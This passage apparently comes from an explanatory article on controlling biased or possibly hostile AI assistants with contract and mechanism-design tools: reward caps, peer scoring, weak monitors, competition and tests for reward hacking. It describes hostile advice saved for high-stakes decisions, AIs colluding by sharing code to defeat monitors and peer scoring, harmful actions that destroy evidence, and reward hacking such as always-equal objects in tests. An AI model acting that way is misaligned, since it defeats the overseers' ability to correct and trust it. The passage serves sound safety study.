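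According to the formula, when the average bias is large, more variance in the bias can reduce the loss. For example, if the bias is exactly 0.4, the loss under the best cap is 0.0747. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5, the average is the same but the loss is 0.0726. The cap limits the extra harm from the larger bias, while the company keeps much of the benefit of the smaller one. Because Bergemann and colleagues define interpretability as low variance, they conclude that better interpretability can increase the loss.

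Accurate information about its assistant cannot increase a company's expected loss, because the company is free to ignore it. The comparison above is consistent with this because it is between two different assistants, one with a bias of exactly 0.4 and one whose bias may be 0.3 or 0.5. If the company has the second assistant and learns its bias, it can choose the right cap each time, and the average loss falls from 0.0726 to 0.0687.

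The company's choice of training method also depends on how it will control the resulting AI. In one example, Bergemann and colleagues consider methods ranging from an average bias of 0.36 with no uncertainty to an average bias of 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.26. If the company will leave the AI free, it does best with an average bias of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.11. If it will use the best cap, it accepts more uncertainty and chooses an average of about 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20.

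If a designer can cancel the average bias with a penalty, only the variance remains, so the best choice changes again, to the method with an average bias of 0.36 and no uncertainty. This method produces the most biased AI available, so choosing it is wise only if the designer is confident that the penalty will work. If the penalty fails and the AI acts freely, the loss is about 0.13, which is higher than the loss from taking the same action every time.

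### Rewards that hold up against unknown actions

A capable AI may have options that its designer has never thought of. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studied a similar problem, in which an employer knows some but not all of the actions available to a worker. The employer judges each contract by its worst result over whatever other actions might exist. Carroll found that, under very general conditions, the best contract is linear, paying the worker a fixed share of output.

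*Robust contracting under double moral hazard* (2023) gives the example of a worker who receives a quarter of the output. If the worker can secure an expected payoff of 1,000, any action they prefer must have an expected payoff of at least 1,000. The expected output must then be at least 4,000, which leaves the employer at least 3,000, even if the employer doesn't know what the action is. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) gives the general formula. If the worker's share is α, the employer receives (1 − α)/α units for each unit the worker receives.

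Suppose the known action produces 6,000 and costs the worker 500 in effort, so that a quarter share leaves the worker with 1,000. For any share α, the employer's guarantee from this action is (1 − α)(6,000 − 500/α), which peaks at about 3,036 when α = √(500/6,000) ≈ 0.29. A bonus contract can give a much weaker guarantee. If the employer pays 1,500 for any output of 3,000 or more, the known action still leaves the worker with 1,000. But if an effortless action that produces exactly 3,000 were available, the worker would prefer it, and each side would get 1,500.

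*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes the general proof in similar terms. For any non-linear contract, there is a situation in which it does no better than some linear contract.

The guarantee weakens if the agent has preferences beyond pay and effort, as an AI might. Suppose the agent values some unknown action at 400 units for its own sake. The quarter share then has to supply only 600, so the output may be as low as 2,400 and the employer's part as low as 1,800. Each unit of private benefit reduces the employer's part by up to 3 units. An AI's designer can make the reward much larger because it does not have to come out of the output. At 100 units of reward per unit of output, a private benefit of 400 can reduce output by at most 4 units. However, the reward must depend on output itself, because enlarging a reward based on a flawed measure of output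 only strengthens the incentive to exploit the flaws.

The penalty on the amount of code changed does not offer this kind of protection. It is linear in one known action, not in the result the company values, so it does not account for how an unfamiliar action would affect that result. For example, an assistant could reduce its penalty by downloading code from elsewhere instead of editing the company's files.

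Carroll's result also fails if some unknown action can do severe harm. UK AISI points out that the result assumes away actions such as corporate sabotage, which AISI does not want to exclude when the agent is an AI. Carroll's model has limited liability, so the worker's pay cannot fall below zero and the employer bears any loss. Suppose an unknown action has a 90% chance of producing 10,000 and a 10% chance of losing 1,000,000. With a quarter share, the worker expects 0.9 × 2,500 = 2,250 and takes the gamble. The employer expects 0.9 × 7,500 − 0.1 × 1,000,000 = −93,250.

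An AI's reward can be negative. If the AI also bore a quarter of the losses, the gamble would be worth −22,750 to it, and it would refuse. This protection depends on someone measuring the loss and applying the penalty afterwards, which may be impossible if the action also destroys the evidence or disables the people in charge. The AI must also respond to a penalty it has never experienced. Blocking the action is safer when the designer can identify it in advance. For actions that nobody can identify in advance, UK AISI leaves open how best to balance reducing the probability of harm against keeping the AI useful.

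### Taking advice from an AI that may be hostile

The company can also make the decision itself and treat the AI's proposal as advice. Since it then chooses the action, the company worries about whether the advice is honest, rather than about unknown actions as Carroll's employer does. Bergemann and colleagues mention two papers that apply robustness ideas to AI recommendations, Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2025) and Dworczak and Smolin's *Robust Trust* (2026).

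A variation on the coding example, worked out here, shows how much advice the company should follow. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the assistant recommends exactly the right repair and a 10% chance that it recommends whatever would do the most harm. The company follows any recommendation between 1/2 − t and 1/2 + t, and replaces anything outside that range with the nearest limit. If q is the probability that the assistant is hostile, the average loss is

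(1 − q)(2/3)(1/2 − t)³ + q(1/12 + t/2 + t²).

The first term is the loss from overruling good advice. The second is the loss from a hostile assistant, which always recommends the limit further from the right answer. With q = 0.1, the best limits are about 0.24 and 0.76, and the total loss is 0.036, compared with 0.058 from following every recommendation between 0 and 1 and 0.083 from ignoring the assistant. Once the probability of hostility reaches one half, the company does best to ignore the advice.

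Subtracting the expected bias from each recommendation would not work against a strategic assistant. If the company always subtracts 0.2, an assistant that wants a larger repair can add 0.2 to its recommendation. Fixed limits avoid this problem because the assistant cannot move the final decision beyond them.

The hardest number to estimate is the probability that the assistant is hostile. A long record of good advice lowers it only if a hostile assistant would have been likely to give bad advice in the same circumstances. A hostile assistant that saves its bad advice for an important decision would have the same record as an honest one, so the company should set tighter limits for decisions that are much more important than those in the record.

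## Using a second AI to correct unknown preferences

Fixed limits protect the company from a hostile assistant, but they also stop it from acting on good advice from an honest one. A second AI may know which kind of assistant the company has, because it has read the assistant's reasoning, checked the same program or gone through similar training. The company doesn't know the second AI's preferences either, so it can't simply trust what that AI says. It needs rules under which both AIs follow their own preferences and still do what the company wants.

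### Why several agents can achieve more than one

Economists call an outcome virtually implementable if, for every margin ε above zero, some set of rules leads the agents to within ε of it. Outcomes can be lotteries, so being close to an outcome can mean producing it with probability close to 1. Hitoshi Matsushima introduced the idea in 1988.

*Virtual Implementation in Nash Equilibrium* (Abreu and Sen, 1991) proved that virtual, or approximate, implementation is nearly always possible with three or more agents who know one another's preferences. Exact implementation is much harder because it requires monotonicity, a condition the economist Eric Maskin identified in 1977. Monotonicity means that if an outcome is right under one set of preferences, it must remain right when preferences change, as long as it doesn't fall relative to any alternative in any agent's ranking.

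Suppose three coding assistants will build one of three designs, A, B or C. All of them like A best, but in some projects they prefer B to C and in others C to B. The assistants know which kind of project they have, but the company does not. The company wants A when they prefer B to C, and B when they prefer C to B.

No rules achieve this exactly. If a set of reports leads to A in a B-over-C project, the assistants can make the same reports in a C-over-B project. All three then get A, their favourite design, so none of them gains by reporting anything else.

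The company can get close to the intended behaviour by accepting a small chance of the wrong design. When the assistants report a B-over-C project, it chooses A 98% of the time and B the other 2%. Any assistant may swap that 2% chance of B for C. No assistant wants the swap if the reports are true, but every assistant wants it if they are false, so the assistants won't keep up the lie. The company can make the chance of B as small as it likes, but without it no assistant would have a reason to object to a false report. Complete rules also need extra parts to stop the assistants from settling on the swap itself.

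With three assistants, the company can settle a dispute by siding with any two that agree, but with only two, it cannot tell which one is lying. Sen and Abreu show that with two agents some targets cannot be achieved even approximately.

Early rules of this kind relied on odd devices, such as a contest to name the highest number. *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* (Abreu and Matsushima, 1992) replaced them with finite rules. Each agent discards any strategy that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do, then discards more assuming the others have done the same, repeating this until only the intended outcome is left. When Glazer and Rosenthal objected to relying on this reasoning, Abreu and Matsushima replied that conventional decision theory accepts it (*A response to Glazer and Rosenthal*, 1992).

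People seem to reason through only a limited number of rounds. Sefton and Yavaş found behaviour consistent with this limit in an experiment whose rules were meant to produce an outcome worse for everyone. Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, found the same limit in a later comparison. An AI might reason further, but a designer would have to test this.

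Where the reasoning does hold, a planner who can randomise and impose arbitrarily small fines can get exactly the intended outcome, rather than only an approximation, from three or more agents who know one another's preferences (Abreu and Matsushima, 1994, *Exact Implementation*).

A single AI offers no such guarantee, because nobody else can contradict what it says about its preferences. Duggan (1997), in *Virtual Bayesian Implementation*, proved that when agents have private information, even virtual implementation requires incentive compatibility. For the bold and cautious assistants, truthful reporting limits the average success rate to 1/2, so neither 99% nor 100% is possible. Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano (2007), in *Robust Virtual Implementation with Incomplete Information*, looked for rules that would work across many possible beliefs. Their result is very permissive but still covers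 only incentive-compatible targets.

With a second AI, the company can make more policies incentive compatible by basing each AI's reward on what the other does or reports. Bergemann and colleagues work out three ways to do this.

### Penalising two AIs for disagreeing

Two assistants each repair their own copy of a program. Both see θ, the amount of code that needs changing, and the company's total loss is the sum of their squared errors. If their biases are 0.2 and −0.2 and the company does not restrict them, the total loss is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

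The company does not know either bias, but it does know how they are related. Bergemann and colleagues assume that assistant 2's bias is a known function of assistant 1's, and that it falls steadily as assistant 1's rises, passing through zero at the same point. The assistants therefore lean in opposite directions, and each can work out the other's bias from its own. The company then rewards both according to D, the difference between their actions. When the biases are always equal and opposite, the reward for each assistant reduces to a penalty on disagreement:

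reward = −(1/(2η) − 1/2) × D².

The company chooses the small number η. At η = 0.1, the penalty is 4.5 × D².

Write e₁ and e₂ for the two errors. Assistant 1 maximises −(e₁ − 0.2)² − 4.5(e₂ − e₁)², and assistant 2 does the same with a bias of −0.2. Setting both slopes to zero gives

e₁ = 0.2 + 4.5(e₂ − e₁) and e₂ = −0.2 − 4.5(e₂ − e₁).

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives e₂ − e₁ = −0.04. The errors are therefore 0.02 and −0.02, and the total loss is 0.0008, a hundredth of what it was. At η = 0.01 the penalty rises to 49.5 × D² and the loss falls to 0.000008. The loss never reaches zero, because the penalty has no effect when the assistants agree exactly.

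If the biases are opposite but unequal, the penalties have to differ too. When assistant 2's bias is always twice as large as assistant 1's and in the opposite direction, the formulas at η = 0.1 give penalties of about 2.8 × D² for assistant 1 and 6.2 × D² for assistant 2. More complicated relationships need a reward that isn't a simple square.

The penalty pulls the assistants towards each other, and they end up near θ only because their biases offset each other. Adding the two equations shows that e₁ + e₂ equals the sum of the biases, however large the penalty is. With biases of 0.2 and −0.1, the penalty of 4.5 × D² still cuts the total loss from 0.05 to about 0.0055. With biases of 0.2 and 0.2, both assistants choose θ + 0.2, so there is no disagreement to penalise and the loss stays at 0.08.

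That failure could be hard to spot at first. If each assistant wrongly believed that the other had the opposite bias, each would choose θ + 0.02. The penalty would seem to work until they learned from each other's repairs that they had the same bias. Shared biases are also the most likely case when two assistants have the same developer or similar training data. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to link the rewards when any pair of biases is possible.

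### Scoring one AI's report against another's

The company can also use what each assistant believes about the other. Bergemann and colleagues give an example with two types and two states that can be applied to releasing software. A program is equally likely to be sound or faulty. If it is sound, neither assistant finds a fault. If it is faulty, exactly one assistant finds the fault, and each is equally likely to do so. Each assistant then decides whether to release its part of the program or hold it back. The company wants both parts released if the program is sound and both held back if it is faulty, but each assistant gets 1 unit of payoff from releasing.

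If the company simply released whenever both reports were clean, an assistant that found a fault would keep quiet. But that assistant also knows something about its colleague, whose check must have come back clean. An assistant with a clean check thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other's was clean too. The company scores each report by

2 × (probability of the other's report) − (sum of the squared probabilities),

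using the beliefs that an assistant making that report ought to hold. Reporting a clean check commits the assistant to probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, whose squares add up to 5/9. If the other assistant also reports a clean check, the score is 4/3 − 5/9 = 7/9.

| | Other reports a clean check | Other reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports a clean check** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Reports a fault** | 1 | −1 |

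If the other assistant is truthful, an assistant whose check found no fault has an expected reward of 5/9 for saying so and 1/3 for inventing a fault. One that found a fault has an expected reward of 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. Telling the truth therefore increases the expected reward by 2/9 in both cases. The company then subtracts 1 from the reward whenever it recommends a release, which offsets the assistants' preference for releasing, and blocks every action it did not recommend. Both assistants do best by telling the truth and complying, so the company gets the right decision every time.

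The same method can produce any policy the AIs are able to carry out, but it requires the company to know a great deal:

- which types of AI are possible
- what each type believes about the other AIs' types, with no two types of the same AI holding the same beliefs
- how much each type values each action, so that the reward can cancel it
- which actions to block.

Larger scores can make up for some of the company's ignorance about an assistant's values. If an assistant values a release at 1.2 instead of 1, it gains 0.2 by hiding a fault, which is less than the 2/9 it loses on the score. If it values a release at 1.3, it would lie unless the company multiplied the scores by at least 1.35. The multiplier has to grow quickly as the types' beliefs become more alike. If one type thought the other assistant's check was clean with probability 0.67 and another type thought 0.66, lying would lower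 a type's score by only 0.0002, so the company would have to multiply the scores by 5,000 to outweigh a gain of 1 unit from lying.

Truthful reporting is also not the only stable outcome. If assistant 1 always reports a clean check and assistant 2 always reports a fault, neither gains by changing its report, and the company never releases anything.

### Tests of peer scoring on language models

A company rarely knows what an AI believes about other AIs. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, avoid this requirement by using another language model to supply the probabilities. This model, which they call the expert, predicts one AI's answer to a question, then sees a second AI's answer and predicts again. The second AI's score is

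log(probability after seeing its answer) − log(probability before).

The score can be calculated without anyone knowing the correct answer. If the probability of the first AI's answer rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. If it falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the score is about −0.7.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs about how their answers are related, honest answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. Real models differ in their beliefs, so a further theorem shows that honesty is approximately optimal if those beliefs are drawn from a common population and there are enough AIs and experts.

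In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer answers with high peer scores over answers with low ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training recovered less when the grades came from a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

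Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores distinguished honest models from deceptive ones. Direct grading did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer scoring still worked when it was more than 100 times the judge's size. They suggest that a weak expert cannot solve the problem alone, so its prediction depends heavily on the answer it sees, and a misleading answer makes that prediction worse than it would for a stronger expert. They found the same trend with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback rather than from an instruction to deceive.

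The scores are much less reliable on single questions. With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, the honest copy of a 7-billion-parameter model outscored its deceptive copy on 80% of questions, but with a 3-billion-parameter expert from the same family, it did so on only 44%. A strong judge is also better than a strong expert at identifying correct answers. At 7 billion parameters, direct grades had a correlation of 0.24 with correctness, compared with −0.16 for peer scores.

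Results also varied by subject. Average peer scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), but not in the humanities (0.02), and they correlated negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). A company should therefore try several experts on tasks whose answers it knows, as Qiu and colleagues recommend, and should not expect the scores to carry over to matters of taste. The experiments tested answers to questions, so they do not show that peer scoring would make an AI report its own preferences truthfully, which Bergemann and colleagues' scheme requires.

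### A weak monitor in charge of a stronger AI

In the third scheme, the second AI supervises the first. The stronger AI, called the actor, sees θ and does the work. The monitor cannot do the work and doesn't see θ, but it learns the actor's bias, perhaps by reading its written reasoning. The monitor has a bias of its own. Bergemann and colleagues compare three levels of authority:

- **Approval:** the monitor either lets the actor act freely or imposes the fixed action 1/2.
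- **Permission sets:** the monitor chooses which actions to allow.
- **Rewards:** the monitor chooses any reward based on the action.

In the numerical example, the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the actor's is either 0 or 0.3. With the power of approval, the monitor lets the actor act freely in both cases, because it would step in only if the actor's bias were above about 0.41 or below about −0.21.

With permission sets, the monitor caps the biased actor at 0.9, although the company would have chosen 0.7. It also forbids the unbiased actor from going below 0.2, because the monitor prefers that actor to do more. With rewards, the monitor makes either actor choose θ + 0.1, which is what the monitor wants. The table shows the company's loss.

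| | Actor's bias is 0 | Actor's bias is 0.3 | Average, 5% chance of bias | Average, 10% chance | Average, 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval** | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0045 | 0.0090 | 0.0180 |
| **Permission sets** | 0.0027 | 0.0633 | 0.0057 | 0.0087 | 0.0148 |
| **Rewards** | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

Approval is best when the chance that the actor is biased is below about 9%, permission sets are best between about 9% and 12%, and rewards are best above that. More authority lets the monitor make better use of what it knows about the actor, but also lets it replace the actor's bias with its own, so the monitor's bias matters as much as the actor's. If the chance of a biased actor is fixed at 5%, rewards are best when the monitor's bias is below about 0.06, permission sets are best between about 0.06 and 0.08, and approval is best above that.

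In all three arrangements, the monitor sets the conditions before the actor acts. In debate training, which researchers have tested as a remedy for reward hacking, the second model instead criticises work the first has already done.

### A menu of rewards for a biased monitor

The company can remove the monitor's influence by letting it choose only from a prepared menu. The menu has one reward schedule for each bias the actor might have, so choosing a schedule amounts to reporting the actor's bias as some value b̂. For actions between 0 and 1, the schedule deducts 2b̂ per unit of action from the actor's reward, which cancels a bias of exactly b̂. It also allows two extreme actions, one far above 1 and one equally far below 0, and blocks all others. The company sets the rewards for the extreme actions so that the actor prefers one of them only if the report is wrong.

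Suppose the company knows only that the monitor's bias is at most 0.1 in either direction. Bergemann and colleagues' formula requires the upper extreme to be above 1 + 0.1 + √(0.1² + 2 × 0.1) ≈ 1.56, so the company could use 1.6 and −0.6. After a truthful report, the actor chooses θ. A monitor with a bias of 0.1 would prefer θ + 0.1 and could try to get it by understating the actor's bias by 0.1. But whenever θ is above 0.9, the actor would then prefer an action above 1 and would choose 1.6. This would triple the monitor's average loss from 0.01 to about 0.03, so the monitor reports truthfully. The company's loss is zero for every monitor bias within the bound.

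This assumes that the monitor reads the actor perfectly. If it honestly misreads the bias as 0.05 too low, the actor overshoots by 0.05 in 95% of cases and jumps to 1.6 in the other 5%. The company's loss is

0.95 × 0.05² + ∫ (1.6 − θ)² dθ from 0.95 to 1 ≈ 0.0024 + 0.0195 = 0.022.

Overestimating the bias by 0.05 causes the same loss. Without the extreme actions, the loss would be only 0.0025. A wider safety margin increases the loss from mistakes. With the upper extreme at 1.8, as in Bergemann and colleagues' illustration, the loss is 0.036.

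With a monitor that is free to choose any reward, and that has a bias of 0.1 and the same misreadings in either direction, the company would lose 0.0125 on average. The menu with extremes at 1.6 and −0.6 is therefore better only if misreadings of 0.05 happen less than about half the time. The menu is also dangerous if the monitor is hostile, because it makes two very bad actions available. If the actor's bias is 0.3 and a hostile monitor reports it as 0, the company loses 0.234, nearly three times what it would lose by making the same repair every time.

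### Competition between AI providers

The coding company might instead choose between rival assistants and let their makers compete for its business. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who compares several AIs and then deals only with the one most useful to her. Her preferences only have to be close to some weighted combination of the AIs' preferences, apart from a constant, so no single AI has to share them. In the paper's example, a doctor chooses between diagnostic models that each favour a different company's drugs, and the favouritism cancels out when averaged over all the models.

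The biased assistants meet this condition whenever one has a positive bias and another has a negative bias. With biases of 0.3 and −0.1, weights of 1/4 and 3/4 give the company's own preferences plus a constant. Unlike the penalty on disagreement, this does not require the company to know the weights or how the biases are related. Two assistants that both have a bias of 0.2 fail the condition, because no weighting removes a shared bias.

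If the weighted combination matches the user's preferences to within ε, Collina and colleagues prove that she gets at least the utility of dealing with a perfectly aligned AI, minus 2ε. The proof supposes that she gets less and derives a contradiction:

1. Any provider could then win her custom by offering what a perfectly aligned AI would offer.
2. In equilibrium, no provider wants to switch, so each likes the current result at least as much as the aligned one.
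3. The weighted combination of their preferences must therefore also rank the current result at least as high.
4. That combination is within ε of her own preferences for each of the two results, so the current result can be at most 2ε worse for her.

The argument assumes that providers care about what the user ends up doing, even when she chooses a rival's AI. It also assumes that providers commit to how their AIs will behave, that they have reached an equilibrium, and that the user can judge each AI correctly. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that such equilibria are hard to compute and that their model is highly stylised.

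Collina and colleagues tested the weighting condition with 100 variants of a prompt for rating 1,000 ethical scenarios, using the ratings from another prompt as the user's preferences. The best weighted combination had about 52% less squared error than the best single variant. For film ratings by real people, the reduction was about 75%, while a simple average did worse than the best single variant. They fitted the weights using the true ratings, so the results show that a good combination existed, but not that competition would find it. In separate simulations of competition between up to six AIs, the user's utility never fell below the predicted minimum and usually rose as more AIs joined.

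### When the AIs collude

All these arrangements assume that each AI looks after its own interests. UK AISI warns that AIs may be better than people at colluding, because an AI could share some of its code or reasoning to prove that it will keep a promise. They might also coordinate in ways that people would not expect and so would not notice.

Of Bergemann and colleagues' three schemes, the penalty on disagreement is the hardest to defeat through a deal between the assistants. With biases of 0.2 and −0.2, assistant 2 could agree to match assistant 1 at θ + 0.2, which removes the disagreement and returns the company's loss to 0.08. Assistant 1 gains about 0.04 from the deal, but assistant 2 loses about 0.12, so assistant 1 has to return a favour worth three times its own gain. Such favours are more likely if the assistants work together on many tasks and care about different ones.

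Peer scoring gives the assistants more to gain from colluding. If both agree to always report a clean check, each scores 7/9 every time, compared with an average of 2/3 for telling the truth, and the company releases every faulty program. Each assistant could score 1 by breaking the agreement and reporting a fault, so the agreement holds only if they can commit to it.

The monitor and the actor can also both gain from a deal. Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the actor's is 0.3. The monitor reports 0.2, and the actor promises never to take the extreme action. The monitor gets the θ + 0.1 it prefers, the actor faces a lighter penalty, and the company's loss rises again from zero to about 0.009. Only the actor has to keep a promise, and doing so lowers its payoff by about 0.006 per decision, far less than the 0.11 it gains from the deal.

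Sen and Abreu extend their result to coalition-proof equilibrium, which also rules out group deals that the members would have no reason to break. The agreement to report only clean checks would not count as such a deal, because each assistant gains by breaking it. But if AIs can bind themselves by showing each other their code, they could keep to the agreement anyway, and the result would not protect the company from it. Competition between providers is also vulnerable to group deals, because the proof considers only one provider changing its offer at a time.

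Deceptive models can defeat peer scoring even without coordinating. Qiu and colleagues proved their theorems only for one model deceiving alone, so they also tested groups of four models in which one, two or three were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive models outscored the honest ones once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, the honest models still generally scored higher when half the group was deceptive, but the results were mixed when three of the four were. The deceptive models were instructed separately and shared no plan, so a coordinated group could do more damage.

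A company can block communication between its AIs, use models from different developers, and check whether they make the same mistakes on tasks with known answers. According to UK AISI, how to define the independence that such schemes need is an open problem. Two models that make unrelated mistakes on routine tests may still recognise a deal that benefits both.

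## Testing whether the reward worked

Every arrangement so far depends on assumptions about people, AIs or measurements, so the company has to check how its assistant behaves. The easiest check is to compare, before training, how the reward ranks sample behaviour with how people rank it. During and after training, the company can compare the proxy score with a measure not used in training, and test the assistant in changed environments.

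### Comparing rankings before training

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. People compare a sample of trajectories, and the designer works out how the reward would rank the same ones by their returns. The coefficient is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in people's ranking and the reward's, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X counts pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y counts pairs tied only in people's ranking. A coefficient of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement.

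Suppose the coding company collects four trajectories and rewards the assistant for the share of tests its code passes.

| Trajectory | People's ranking | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Repairs the whole fault** | 1st | 95% |
| **Repairs part of the fault** | 2nd | 60% |
| **Changes nothing** | 3rd | 20% |
| **Returns memorised answers** | 4th | 100% |

Four trajectories make six pairs. The reward matches people's preferences on the three pairs without memorised answers and contradicts them on the other three, so the coefficient is (3 − 3)/6 = 0. It would have been 1 if the sample had not included memorised answers.

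The sample of trajectories therefore matters more than the formula. Muslimani and colleagues suggest choosing different kinds of trajectories, for instance from partly trained agents that learned from different rewards. In their small test environment, coefficients based on 12 trajectories correlated strongly with those based on 1,200. A coding assistant can fail in far more ways than an agent on a small grid, so the company should also write examples of the failures it fears.

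The coefficient also doesn't account for how much each disagreement matters. In an example from the same paper, a self-driving car gets a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Most people would prefer staying parked, but they would agree with the ranking of the other five pairs among these four policies, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Yet if perfectly safe driving is unavailable, the one disputed pair determines whether the car takes a 10% risk of crashing. Changing the crash penalty to −100 lowers the risky policy's return to −1 and raises the coefficient to 1.

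In a study in the 2025 paper, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards. They picked the one that trained the better policy 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. The expert ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so the study did not test the effect of inconsistent or wrong expert judgements.

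In a harder task from *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags. A human expert had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and each participant saw 15 of those pairs. Five participants saw only the return of each trajectory, and the other six also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% in the other group (p = 0.042). Participants with the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload.

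The difference is uncertain. The average of 20% has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is possible among five people only if one person's reward succeeded almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. One more person with a successful reward would have roughly doubled that group's average. The coefficient also saved little work, since participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

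Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient directly. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, lap times averaged 270.7 seconds with this method and 277.7 with the standard way of learning from comparisons. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the two methods had similar returns of 1,011 and 991, while training on the environment's built-in reward gave 2,540. Some of that gap may arise because the preferences of the people who rated the robot differed from the built-in reward.

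### Rewards that fit only one learning algorithm

Designers often test a reward by training on it, watching the result and adjusting the reward's weights. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that all eight research teams that described their process had worked this way. This can lead to overfitting, where the reward works only with the learning algorithm or environment used to adjust it. Booth and colleagues described this danger in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and found that specialists struggle to set even four weights in a very small environment.

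One such environment is a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Suppose the designer's algorithm rarely finds the water, so the designer raises the reward for not being thirsty until the agent learns to drink, and it then eats as well. A more thorough algorithm might find that the agent gets more reward by staying beside the water and never eating. The reward seemed right only because the first algorithm was too weak to maximise it.

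A designer can check for this by training on the finished reward with algorithms that played no part in the adjustments. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) evaluated each reward with three algorithms, many settings and ten random starting points. Repeating the training this way is practical on a small grid but expensive for a large language model, which is one reason to compare rankings first.

### Choosing an independent measure

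A measure is independent only if the designer keeps it out of the reward and does not use it to choose the reward's weights or the final policy. If the company repeatedly picks whichever assistant does best in an expert review, it will start to favour assistants that exploit the reviewers' mistakes.

Testing a model on new tasks does not give an independent measure if the same flawed judge scores them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The trained model's reward rose on problems it had never seen, while the accuracy of its final answers fell. They detected this failure only by comparing the model's answers with the correct ones, which they had kept out of training. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from problem to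 problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

People's judgements can also be a poor check if people cannot see what matters. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write rewards and revise them after seeing the results. Two of its authors rated videos of the trained robots. Their ratings of task completion correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark's score for simple arm movements such as pressing a button, but at only 0.36 for care tasks and 0.26 for humanoid robots. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's arm, but at one point it pressed with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Video does not show contact force, so the company would need a force sensor.

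The benchmark's score was unreliable too. Of 67 humanoid policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. Simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned a comparable reward for walking and crawling. The study had only two raters, so it can't establish how often such failures happen. But it shows that a low correlation may reflect a fault in either measure, so the company has to inspect the cases where the two disagree.

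### What a widening gap looks like

The warning sign is a proxy score that keeps rising while an independent measure stalls or falls. A constant gap between the two may only mean that the independent measure is harder.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) studies this process in models learning to write programs. The reward was the share of tests a program passed, out of an incomplete set. The model could cheat in three ways, one of which was to return an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. A complete set of tests served as the independent measure.

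At each stage of training, Beigi and colleagues also showed the model the same set of cheating programs. They asked it whether each program solved the task, whether the incomplete tests would accept the program, and how the program exploited those tests. Two other language models graded the answers, and the warning score was the share of programs for which all three answers received high grades. The table gives the sequence for the main 14-billion-parameter model.

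| Training step | What happened |
|---|---|
| **About 27** | The model began to judge correctness well |
| **About 47** | It began to predict what the incomplete tests would accept |
| **About 100** | Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% |
| **About 103** | It began to explain how programs exploited the tests |
| **About 124** | The warning score passed 35% |
| **About 164** | Cheating reached 25% of its programs and kept rising |
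| **End of training** | It passed 86% on the incomplete tests and 12% on the complete ones |

The pass rate on the complete tests peaked about 60 steps before cheating became common. The warning score helped predict later cheating beyond what the current cheating rate showed. At stages where the model cheated less than 5% of the time but had a high warning score, the cheating rate twenty steps later was 37%. At stages where it already cheated 15% to 30% of the time but had a low warning score, the later rate was only 25%.

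Reading the model's written reasoning was less informative than asking it direct questions. About a third of the exploit explanations that the questions drew out did not appear in what the model wrote while solving tasks. The questions work only if the designer already has examples of cheating to ask about. Beigi and colleagues tested only coding tasks and known exploits, and they call the 35% threshold descriptive, so a company would have to find its own threshold.

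### Changing the environment and the tests

An assistant may behave well in tests only because they resemble its training. In the simulations of *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), searching for informative driving environments with software improved the reward faster than choosing environments by difficulty. One useful environment was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the reward led the self-driving car to crash. The company should include ordinary-looking tests as well as hard-looking ones, choosing cases where the remaining candidate objectives favour different behaviour.

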